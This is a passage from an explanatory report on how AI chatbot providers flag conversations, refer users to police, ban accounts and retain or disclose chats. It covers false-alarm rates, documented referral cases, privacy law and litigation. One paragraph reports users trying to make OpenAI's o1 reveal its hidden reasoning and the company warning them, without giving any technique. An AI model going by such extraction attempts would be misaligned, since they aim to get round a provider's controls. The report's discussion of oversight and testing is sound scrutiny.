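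In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At an arts school there, about one student in four had messages or documents that set off an alert, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student at the school was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The arts school's rate may be higher because its students write more fiction, though they might also be more troubled or use their school accounts more.

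A counsellor in the district defended false alarms as a chance to meet a student she might not otherwise have met. Her defence is fair when a false alarm leads to a meeting with a counsellor, but not when it brings armed officers to the door. A school can therefore sensibly accept much lower precision than an AI company can when it calls the police.

The school safety program in Polk County, Florida, received far fewer alerts, nearly 500 in four years in a district of more than 100,000 students. Officers said that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation, or about one for every seven alerts. The hospitalisations show that officials acted on those alerts, but not that the alerts were correct, because an evaluation can find that the child was in no danger.

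Other districts are hard to compare because, as Lurye reported, the software companies don't disclose their false alert rates and schools don't always track them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, sued a Texas district for records of its monitoring and lost in the trial court in March 2026.

### What happens to child-safety reports

The numbers are much larger for reports of child sexual abuse material. These reports can be wrong, or correct but of no use to the police.

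In 2025, Amazon's AI division sent about 1.1 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. Staff later found that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The division had been scanning data for training AI models, not customers' chats, so the errors didn't send police to anyone's home. Amazon has retracted the false reports and now has people check material from the public web before reporting it.

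This is the closest real case to the worked example, because software searched a huge collection for something rare and nobody checked the results before passing them on. Such material can be very rare. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as abuse material, about one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2021/1232* (2025).

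Microsoft and others can still get usable results at such low base rates because much of the scanning compares files with known images. NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. No such list could exist for threats, since the same sentence can be a plan or a joke depending on who writes it.

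Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024. Just over half of them, 106,353, were relevant under German criminal law, according to the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). American companies report under American law, and some of the material may be legal in Germany, so the other half weren't all software errors. The BKA forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, its president said in heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can presumably combine several tips, so these figures don't imply a precision of 8%, but officers clearly had to sort through many reports for each case they forwarded.

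The Stanford Internet Observatory's 2024 study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, draws on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society. Respondents thought the reporting system enormously valuable, and it has led police to abused children. But officers couldn't tell which reports to follow up first. Two reports might each describe a person uploading a single image, with no indication that one would lead nowhere and the other would uncover ongoing abuse.

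The study doesn't give an error rate. It attributes low-quality reports to causes such as staff turnover and companies' reluctance to spend engineers' time on filling in the form properly. Some companies report viral "meme" images without ticking the box that identifies them as memes, so police have to close those cases one by one. NCMEC can't simply tell companies what to look for, because a federal appeals court has treated it as part of the government, and its instructions might turn a company's private search into a government search.

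Later figures suggest that the problem was widespread. Police said they could not act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on in 2025. More than 90% of xAI's reports were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's for lack of information.

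A report can be unusable without being false. xAI's old reports became more useful after it resubmitted them with names, locations and other details. This complicates the case for having companies hand over as little as possible, because a referral with too little information wastes officers' time and may send them to the wrong house. But including enough information exposes more about somebody who may have done nothing.

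The European Commission's report also covers users who challenged a decision. In 2024, people in the EU contested Meta's action on about 76,900 items, and the company reversed about 1,800 of those decisions, or 2.3%. Google restored 19 accounts after 216 complaints, or nearly 9%. These percentages aren't error rates, because some people wrongly accused of something so shameful won't complain, some guilty users will, and each company judges its own decisions.

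EU law requires the companies to publish the number and rate of their false positives for this scanning, but the Commission found that they had submitted different kinds of information that weren't necessarily comparable. Breyer, who campaigns against the scanning, argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that the EU shouldn't make it permanent on the basis of such poor data. AI companies' error rates could also be hard to compare if lawmakers required them without specifying exactly how to calculate them.

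### Language, dialect and disability

Error rates for some groups can be much higher than the average. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets was up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who had labelled the tweets. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them about its dialect.

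Human review can repeat the software's mistakes. If reviewers misread a dialect in the same way as the people who labelled the training data, their review won't help the user much.

Ben Hutchinson and colleagues found in 2020 that language software rated sentences as more toxic or negative when they mentioned disabilities. They also found that online discussions of mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often. A classifier that learned from such text might treat a user's psychiatric diagnosis as a sign of danger.

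In the best-known language error, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software mistranslated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. They released him after a few hours.

Today's models understand dialects and context far better than these systems did, so the gaps may have narrowed. A company could easily check by running the same harmless complaint through its classifier in several languages and dialects, with and without a mention of, say, bipolar disorder. It could then publish how often each version was flagged.

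A false alarm could also harm a gay student more than a straight one, even if Gaggle flagged both groups equally often. In Vancouver, the monitoring may have revealed to school staff that at least six students were gay or transgender or had gender dysphoria, according to Newsday.

### Missed attacks against false alarms

A company can nearly always catch more dangerous users by accepting more false alarms. Suppose the investigators in the worked example become less strict, so that they report 99% of the dangerous users they see but also 10% of the harmless ones. They now report about 100 more dangerous users and about 1,080 more harmless ones, so precision falls from 89% to 48%.

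Whether that is worth it depends on how often a referral prevents an attack. If the police prevent an attack in one in ten cases where the person really is dangerous, the strict investigators wrongly report about one harmless person for each attack prevented. The ratio is much worse for the additional reports from the less strict investigators, at about 106 harmless people for each additional attack prevented.

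Many people would accept even that if the attack were a school shooting and the false alarm meant a polite conversation with police at the door. They might change their minds if it meant an arrest or a forced hospital stay. The argument for more reporting is therefore stronger where police respond gently, but a company that refers users in many countries can't assume they will.

People, not the software, missed the danger in the Tumbler Ridge case, so a better classifier wouldn't have changed the decision. OpenAI's looser criteria would have changed it, but the most important unknown in the argument over that case is how many harmless users those criteria also cover.

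### Figures that would settle much of the dispute

OpenAI could answer part of the question with data it already has or could ask for. The most useful figures would be:

- how many users the software flagged for violence, and how many remained after each human stage
- what the police found in each referred case, such as a weapon, a written plan or nothing of concern
- how often reviewers agreed with one another
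- how many people who later committed serious violence had used the service, and whether the software or the staff had noticed them
- how all of these differ by language and, where the company can test it, by dialect and disability

Outsiders would learn a lot from the outcomes of just one quarter's referrals. With 200 cases, an estimate of precision would have a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish 9% from 89%. The promised safety report could include that estimate.

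Someone would have to decide what counts as a correct referral. If police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may only have been writing fiction. Charges aren't a reliable test, because prosecutors can charge someone over the message itself. A better test would be whether police found evidence of preparation outside the chat, with people outside the company checking a sample of those findings.

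Missed attackers are harder to count. In the worked example, reviewers wrongly dismiss about 59 dangerous users among almost 1.2 million dismissed flags, or one in 20,000. An auditor who reread 10,000 dismissed flags at random would probably find none of the 59, and might conclude that the reviewers never miss anyone. A better method is to start from known attacks and trace them back to the attackers' accounts, as investigators did after Tumbler Ridge. That works only if the provider still has the records, and it is impossible with a sealed chat.

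## What happens to people who are flagged

AI companies don't publish what happened to the users they reported to the police, but court files, police records and news stories describe a few cases. The outcomes range from a guilty plea to a search that found nothing. Other users lose their accounts without any police involvement, which can also be serious.

### The Florida financial analyst

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida started telling ChatGPT about a break-up. He described his former girlfriend's hobbies, the places she went and his jealousy of other men. Then he wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month" (Berrien, *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*). He talked of waiting for her in a sports centre car park, shooting her if she turned him down, and then killing himself. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but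 his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

OpenAI reported the man to the FBI in May, and the county sheriff's office received about two months of his ChatGPT messages. Deputies went to check on the woman, who was 21. She said he had been jealous and controlling, and she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He had since kept contacting her from app-generated phone numbers, and she had saved screenshots. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), which draws on court records, reports that detectives compared these anonymous messages with the chats and found details unique to him.

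Police arrested him that month. He got out on $100,000 bail and lost his job. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats and unlawful use of a communication device, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. The judge withheld adjudication, so he has no formal conviction, and gave him eight years' probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. He must not have weapons or contact the woman, and he must attend a programme for abusive partners.

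This is the best argument for referral among the known cases. The police could compare what he told ChatGPT with what he had done, and the woman's evidence showed that he was already harassing her. She might have gone to the police herself, but she was frightened of him, and OpenAI's report meant that she didn't have to contact them first. The timing is less impressive because, according to 박, he threatened in March to kill her by the end of the month, so the deadline had apparently passed before OpenAI contacted the FBI.

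### The Brazilian farmer

A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo also wrote to ChatGPT for about two months. In one message, he said he had offered someone 50,000 (presumably reais) to kill him and his eight-year-old son, but the person had refused because the boy was a child. He said he liked seeing people suffer, and asked about the effects of toxic substances and where his urge to kill came from, according to Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*.

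OpenAI's report reached the state police on 16 June. Officers believed he planned to kill his son by the 20th, and they arrested him on the 19th as he left his house. Their decision to act quickly seems reasonable, since a child appeared to be in danger and the date was close.

The long detention is harder to defend. A court released him on 13 August, after 54 days, because the police hadn't finished their investigation and prosecutors hadn't charged him. He had to wear an ankle monitor and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. His lawyer denies he is guilty. In November, his release was still the latest development in Rijo's account.

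The police could check parts of his story outside the chat, for example by finding the person who had supposedly turned down the money. The lack of charges may mean they found little to support it, or that the investigation is slow. Until someone publishes the result, we can't tell whether OpenAI prevented a murder or reported a man who was describing thoughts that frightened him.

### The woman who used Claude as a diary

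The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported in September 2026 had threatened an immediate attack on a sheriff's office. In her later message about a new gun, she added that this was a "100% last chance", according to Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude like a diary.

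The charge against her carries up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Wilkins's report on the arrest doesn't mention whether deputies found a gun. On 1 December, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* still described her only as charged.

Her messages named a target, a time and a weapon, so a referral seems reasonable even under fairly strict criteria. The felony charge is more doubtful, because the publicly known case against her consists of words she typed to Claude, whereas the analyst had been harassing a real person.

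### Threats against Anthropic

In several other cases, the users had threatened the company that reported them. Anthropic told San Francisco police about threats to its executives and staff at least nine times in 2026, and five of those threats came through Claude or customer support. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes the police records behind these figures, which the San Francisco Standard reviewed. In those five cases, the company gave the police details such as the user's name, email address, phone number and billing address. In November it also reported a man in South Korea to the FBI.

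| Month in 2026 | What the user wrote | What staff or police thought | What happened to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, said he would come to the office with his pistol | A security employee found a history of violence and considered the threat credible | He kept his account |
| July | A user threatened to take explosives to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | An Anthropic analyst did not consider the threat credible | It is unclear whether police arrested anyone |
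| August | A man said he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights" | The employee who spoke to police was not worried for his own safety | Anthropic banned him, and police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September |
| November | A man in South Korea threatened to blow up the headquarters | Police found no explosives and decided he was not dangerous | Police ended the investigation at his home |

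The Oklahoma man accepts that Anthropic was right to report him. He had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app, couldn't reach a human support agent, and lost his temper. The August user, who says he was joking, told the Standard he was embarrassed. Anthropic's spokesperson called that case "our safeguards process working as intended". The company has reason to worry, since a few days later its security guards stopped a man in the lobby who said an executive would be killed.

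Even so, several of these reports don't look much like emergencies. Anthropic reported the July bomb threat the day after the explosion was supposed to happen, and its offices were closed that week. In August, the employee told police that the company wanted the incident documented. If the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, wanting a record wouldn't meet its emergency test, though Anthropic could try to rely on the Act's exception for protecting its own rights or property.

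The South Korean case is the clearest false alarm. On 24 November, a man in his forties got annoyed with Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He also threatened to send explosives as freight (김, 2026, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*). Anthropic reported him at once, the FBI contacted the Korean police, and they traced him through his IP address. Officers reached his flat on 2 December, eight days after the threats, with a tactical unit on standby. He told them, "I was just swearing at it as a joke" (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*).

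Nobody was hurt, and the South Korean man whose home police raided doesn't seem to have spent time in custody. Moon wrote that the police were still considering whether the man could face charges. A day later, New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that they had closed the case.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg with two mass shootings to show the stakes of referral. The study's summary doesn't include what the user said or what the officers found, so the call-out can't count for or against referral. It does show that armed officers may respond in Europe as well as in the United States.

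### When the police see only half the conversation

In both OpenAI cases, investigators apparently worked from the user's messages alone. The farmer's lawyer has objected to this. A deputy who read the Florida analyst's file noticed the same gap, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises USA Today's reporting.

Suppose a man is writing a crime novel with a chatbot. When it asks how the killer should strike, he types, "With a knife, tonight, while she's asleep." An officer who receives only that line can't tell that it's about a character. Or suppose the chatbot is the first to mention a way into a building, and the user replies that it would work. Without the chatbot's messages, the user seems to have thought of it himself.

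In the July bomb threat, the user wrote "NO YOU CALL 911" and "I'M NOT IN CRISIS", which make most sense as replies to a chatbot that had just suggested calling for help. They read more like an argument with Claude than an announcement to the police, although the user also named an explosive and a time.

ChatGPT's missing replies could just as easily hurt the user's case. If ChatGPT kept urging the farmer to see a doctor and he kept returning to the same plan, the full conversation might look worse than his messages alone.

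How much a missing reply matters depends on what other evidence the police have. In Florida, they had the woman's screenshots, and the deputy thought the analyst's messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. In Brazil, the chat is central to the investigation, so a missing reply could change how a judge understands the case.

In the August case, Anthropic cited its internal policy and refused to show San Francisco police any of the messages, the journalist Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect. This kept the rest of the man's chat private, but it left officers with a name and the company's description of what he had written, so they couldn't judge the wording for themselves.

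Police can usually get the missing text with a warrant, though this may take a long time when the company is in another country. The user could also supply it himself if he can still open his account, but a ban can prevent him from retrieving the replies that might clear him.

### Whether a message to a machine can be a criminal threat

A prosecutor can use a chat as evidence of another crime, such as stalking, even if only software received it. The lack of a human recipient matters a good deal when the message itself is the alleged crime.

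Florida's law on written threats covers threats to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting. The person must send or post the threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", but the target doesn't have to see it. Prosecutors can argue that a chat with Claude qualifies because Anthropic's staff may read flagged messages, and in this case they did.

On the prosecutors' reading, the company's monitoring helps turn private writing into a felony. The same sentence wouldn't count in a paper diary kept in a locked drawer, and probably wouldn't in a chat that nobody at the provider can open. A defence lawyer would say the legislature meant people who put threats where others might see them, such as on social media or in a group chat. That seems closer to the purpose of a law against threats, although the wording is broad enough to allow the prosecutors' reading.

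In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution also bars the state from punishing someone for a threat unless they at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see their words as threatening violence. A user who truly believed that nobody would read her messages has a good defence. That defence would be weaker if she had seen a clear notice that staff read flagged chats, so the published rules that protect users from surprise could also make them easier to convict.

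Federal law makes it a crime to send across state lines a threat to injure someone. In 1997, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges over emails in which a student and another man shared fantasies about hurting women and girls. The court reasoned that the men had not sent the emails to intimidate anyone or to achieve some goal through intimidation. By that test, most of what people type to a chatbot in anger wouldn't be a threat. Some other federal courts have not required a purpose of intimidation, so the result could depend on where the user lives.

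The Florida analyst admitted making written threats, but he took a plea deal before any court had to decide whether his chats alone would have been enough to convict him. Prosecutors also had the messages his former girlfriend received. The Florida woman's case could produce a ruling on the question if it goes to trial. South Korean police faced the same uncertainty because the man there had sent his threat to a chatbot rather than posting it publicly.

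The warehouse worker would have a further defence, because his message doesn't clearly threaten violence at all.

### Losing an account

A provider can ban someone within minutes and without involving the police. A casual user may only have to switch to another chatbot. Others may lose years of conversations, drafts and project files, and a small firm that built its product on the provider's API may be unable to operate until it finds a replacement.

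The best-documented example predates ChatGPT. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had automatically uploaded the photos to Google, which disabled his account over "harmful content" two days after he took them. Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation. Kashmir Hill revealed the case in the New York Times in August 2022.

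He lost his emails, his contacts, and the photos and videos of his son's first years. His mobile phone service was with Google too, so he lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes he needed for other accounts. Police used a search warrant to get everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to tell him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked.

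Google still refused to restore the account after he sent it the police report. When Hill wrote, the police had his data on a thumb drive, and he was trying to get a copy. Google told her that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photos, and that they had also found a worrying video in the account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Human review did not protect his account, because the reviewers had the pictures but not the conversation with the nurse.

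A chatbot company could easily make the same mistake, because people now send chatbots photos of rashes and injuries and ask what they might be.

Fiction writers are at risk of being flagged because their stories often include things that would be alarming if they were true. In 2021, the company behind AI Dungeon, a storytelling game that used OpenAI's models, introduced a filter for sexual content involving children because some players had been producing it. Players complained that the filter also blocked innocent text, such as a mention of an "8-year-old laptop", and were angry to learn that staff might read private stories it flagged.

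In 2024, a romance novelist lost access to ten unfinished works in Google Docs, about 222,000 words in all, after Google's software flagged her files as inappropriate, Madeline Ashby reported in Wired. The cause may have been the way she shared drafts with early readers, rather than the sex scenes.

Unlike novelists, security researchers really do attempt what the software is designed to detect. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed people who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access if they committed further violations. One recipient, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, complained that the policy got in the way of safety research. Earlier that year, hundreds of researchers and other signatories had asked AI companies to promise not to suspend people for good-faith testing.

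Companies can reduce this harm by verifying researchers in advance. That helps people whose employer can vouch for them more than it helps independent researchers or students.

A company's response to a flag can be hard to predict. Anthropic reported the Oklahoma man to the police over a threat it considered credible, and he says he still uses Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, threatened to cut people off for questions that endangered nobody. A ban may do more damage than a short police visit to someone whose work is in the account, and it isn't simply a milder step on the way to a referral.

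A company can also keep watching someone after it has dealt with the original incident. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", according to Boguslaw. Its security team already knew of some of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. Boguslaw sees this as "pre-crime" policing of AI's opponents. The company needs to notice when a threat is escalating, but people can't correct a file they don't know about.

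### Which view the cases support

The Florida analyst's case is a strong example for people who want more reporting, because a company saw a detailed plan and the police found a woman who needed protection. The Oklahoma case supports their view a little, since the security employee found a history of violence and the man doesn't object. Their main example is still the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

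The South Korean case counts against them. So does the July bomb threat, because Anthropic gave the police a user's details over a threat that its own analyst didn't believe. The farmer's case could count for or against them. The Florida woman's case supports a referral better than it supports a long prison sentence.

These examples fit the argument for rare referrals under published conditions fairly well. The analyst would probably have met Cheon and colleagues' criteria, because he named a victim and described preparations in detail. A reviewer who had to confirm a real intention to attack might have stopped the report on the South Korean man. Sealed chats would also have prevented that visit, but they would have hidden the analyst's messages.

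This handful of published cases can't give us an error rate. Reporters usually learn about a referral from an arrest report, a court file or the user, so a polite visit that leads nowhere may never become public. A successful visit may also stay private if the police persuade someone to accept treatment and keep the matter confidential. But a search by armed officers over a joke is reported around the world. We don't know whether the published cases make referrals look better or worse than they are.

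OpenAI's two examples, the farmer's case and apparently the analyst's, don't help much. Police arrested both men in the second quarter of 2026, so neither referral is among the roughly 200 that OpenAI counted for the third quarter.

The San Francisco police records are the closest to a proper sample, because they include reports that didn't lead to an arrest. But they cover only one company's reports to one police force, and only threats against that company. The company's staff may report these threats sooner than threats against strangers, or they may know more about whether the danger is real.

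## How long flagged conversations are kept and who gets them later

Soon after visiting his flat, South Korean police closed the case of the man who said his threats to blow up Anthropic's headquarters were a joke, but the company can keep its record of them for years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows it to keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the software's "trust and safety classification scores" for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore keep the text until November 2028 and the scores until November 2033.

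### What the providers publish

Anthropic is more specific about flagged material than its competitors. The table compares its policies with those in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's privacy pages for Gemini, Microsoft's answers about consumer Copilot, and a similar page from xAI (2025). The column headings show how recent each page is.

| | OpenAI (November 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (May 2026) | Microsoft (August 2026) | xAI (May 2025) |
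|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months unless the user changes it | 18 months unless the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | 72 hours | Not stated | Up to 30 days |
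| Flagged chats | Not stated | Up to 2 years | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chats a person has reviewed | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 3 years | Not stated | Not stated |
| Risk scores | Not stated | Up to 7 years | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Companies can keep a flagged or reviewed conversation even after the user deletes it. For business customers, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days "unless flagged as a Usage Policy violation". Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. OpenAI and xAI make exceptions to deletion for security and legal reasons but don't say how long those exceptions last.

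OpenAI still had the Tumbler Ridge user's June 2025 chats eight months later, after the shooting. This doesn't show how long it normally keeps such chats, because in June 2025 a court order barred it from deleting most consumer chats.

Anthropic's two-year retention period depends only on whether its software flags a chat. The company's page doesn't list a shorter period for flags that a reviewer dismisses. Most flags for rare dangers are probably false, so many of the chats Anthropic keeps this way could be innocent.

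Some information from a chat outlasts it in other forms. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company's safety features may draw on earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even if the user has turned memory off. Stanford researchers who examined AI developers' privacy policies criticised long retention and a general lack of transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*.

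### Why providers keep flagged material

Providers need some record of banned users to recognise them if they return. OpenAI normally removes a phone number from its system 30 days after a user deletes their account, but its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* makes an exception for accounts disabled over a violation. Such records don't always stop banned users from returning, as the Tumbler Ridge user's second account showed.

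Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its strongest models is also meant to reveal long-running campaigns, such as espionage and data extortion. That is a good reason to keep recent traffic, but it doesn't justify keeping a single angry message for two years.

A provider also needs the text if a user appeals a ban or somebody sues. A court can penalize a provider that destroys evidence after a lawsuit becomes likely.

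Flagged chats are also useful for training detectors, and Anthropic reserves the right to use them this way. Examples of false alarms could make the detectors more accurate, but the wrongly flagged user gets little benefit, and the engineers don't usually need to know who she is.

### What data protection law requires

The GDPR lets companies keep personal data in a form that identifies someone only as long as their purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. Companies must tell people the retention period or, if they can't, the criteria they use to set it. If a company cites only "security or legal obligations", users have little idea whether it will keep their data for two months or ten years.

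Users can ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or must keep it by law. Google relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for reviewing flagged chats, which also gives users in the EU and UK a right to object. If a user objected, Google would have to show compelling reasons that outweigh the user's interests, or a need for the data in a legal claim. If a reviewer had cleared the user, the company would have a much weaker case for keeping the chat under their name.

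People can also demand that a company correct inaccurate data, though this works poorly for risk scores. The company could reply that a score of 0.9 accurately records what its software predicted, even if the prediction was wrong. The user could at least ask the company to add the reviewer's conclusion to the record.

A lesser-known GDPR right can help a user who is fighting a ban. If the company no longer needs her data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can ask the company to keep it and stop using it for most other purposes.

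The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California lets residents ask larger businesses to delete their data, with exceptions for security and legal duties. It also requires those businesses to disclose how long they keep data or the criteria they use to decide.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted users' chats because ChatGPT's replies might reproduce their journalism.

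In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order to stop OpenAI from deleting that evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that one user's astonished post about it drew more than a million views.

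According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to free and personal accounts, the Team plan and most API customers, but not to Enterprise and Edu customers or API customers whose text OpenAI never stored.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The following month, the company said it was still holding some data from April to September because the Times wanted it kept, but that it was no longer required to hold chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations. A police warrant also creates such an obligation, so people who deleted chats that summer could not be sure the chats were gone.

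By then the publishers also wanted to read some of the chats. OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, according to a court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026). The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

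OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million. OpenAI appealed, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's replies. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats.

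Wang answered that unrelated chats could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance. The safeguards were the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting what the lawyers could do with the evidence.

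Removing those details was difficult. OpenAI's first version, delivered in December, contained about 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, which the judge estimated at more than a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable", and the company supplied a less redacted version in January. Redacting less makes a chat easier to understand but leaves more clues to who wrote it.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, after the parties agreed how to protect users' identities. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the order. The chats predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two collections brought the total to 108 million.

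OpenAI's users complained that it was keeping too much, but the publishers allege that it deleted billions of chats after they sued and went on deleting some even after the May 2025 order. The publishers asked for sanctions in July. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". Wang had said in February that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether the company had complied.

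The court hadn't ruled on whether the copying was fair use by 2 November 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI says it has complied with the order for 20 million chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* also says that Anthropic was willing to hand over five million conversations in its own case.

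A flagged user probably had little to fear from the publishers' lawyers, who were looking for copied journalism in chats without names. The preservation order posed a greater risk because it kept identifiable chats available to anyone else with the legal power to demand them.

### Chats in ordinary lawsuits

People's chats can also become evidence in their own disputes. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found chatbot logs cited in 12 US court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't present everything they obtain.

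In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, and the companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In one conversation, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against the fourth. His lawyer said the chats had no bearing on that.

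In civil cases, the other side often gets chats from the user's own devices. In Michigan, a tyre salesman's former employer sued him, and the salesman's lawyer offered a full search of his devices to show openness. The search turned up a chat in which he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

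The warehouse worker could face a similar search if he sued over his dismissal. The employer's lawyers would want his message that his supervisor was "going to pay for this", and deleting it once he was planning to sue could hurt his case.

Private litigants would have more trouble getting the message from the provider. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it generally bars the provider from disclosing message contents to them. The Act's limits on disclosing account records are looser, and a lawyer could argue that a risk score is an account record. If that argument succeeded, the lawyer could obtain a worker's score without the message that led to it.

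### The Heppner and Warner rulings

Two American rulings from early 2026 concern people who used a chatbot to prepare for court. In *Heppner*, a financial executive learned he was under investigation for fraud and asked Claude about possible defence strategies. Prosecutors obtained the chats from his devices under a search warrant.

Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that prosecutors could use the executive's chats with Claude. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply, because Claude isn't a lawyer and the executive's own lawyers hadn't asked him to consult it. Rakoff also ruled that the chats weren't protected as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, because the lawyers had neither prepared nor directed them. A jury convicted the executive in May.

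In *Warner*, a woman suing without a lawyer used ChatGPT to help with her case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled that she didn't have to hand over her chats, which he treated as her own work product. Sharing work product with an opponent can destroy the protection, but Patti reasoned that chatbots "are tools, not persons", according to Business Today's *Your chats with AI chatbot could land you in trouble* (2026).

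The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The woman was acting as her own lawyer, while the executive had lawyers but used Claude without involving them. But the judges disagreed about whether typing into a chatbot is like telling another person or like writing in a notebook. Neither ruling binds other courts, and *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes the work-product question as unsettled.

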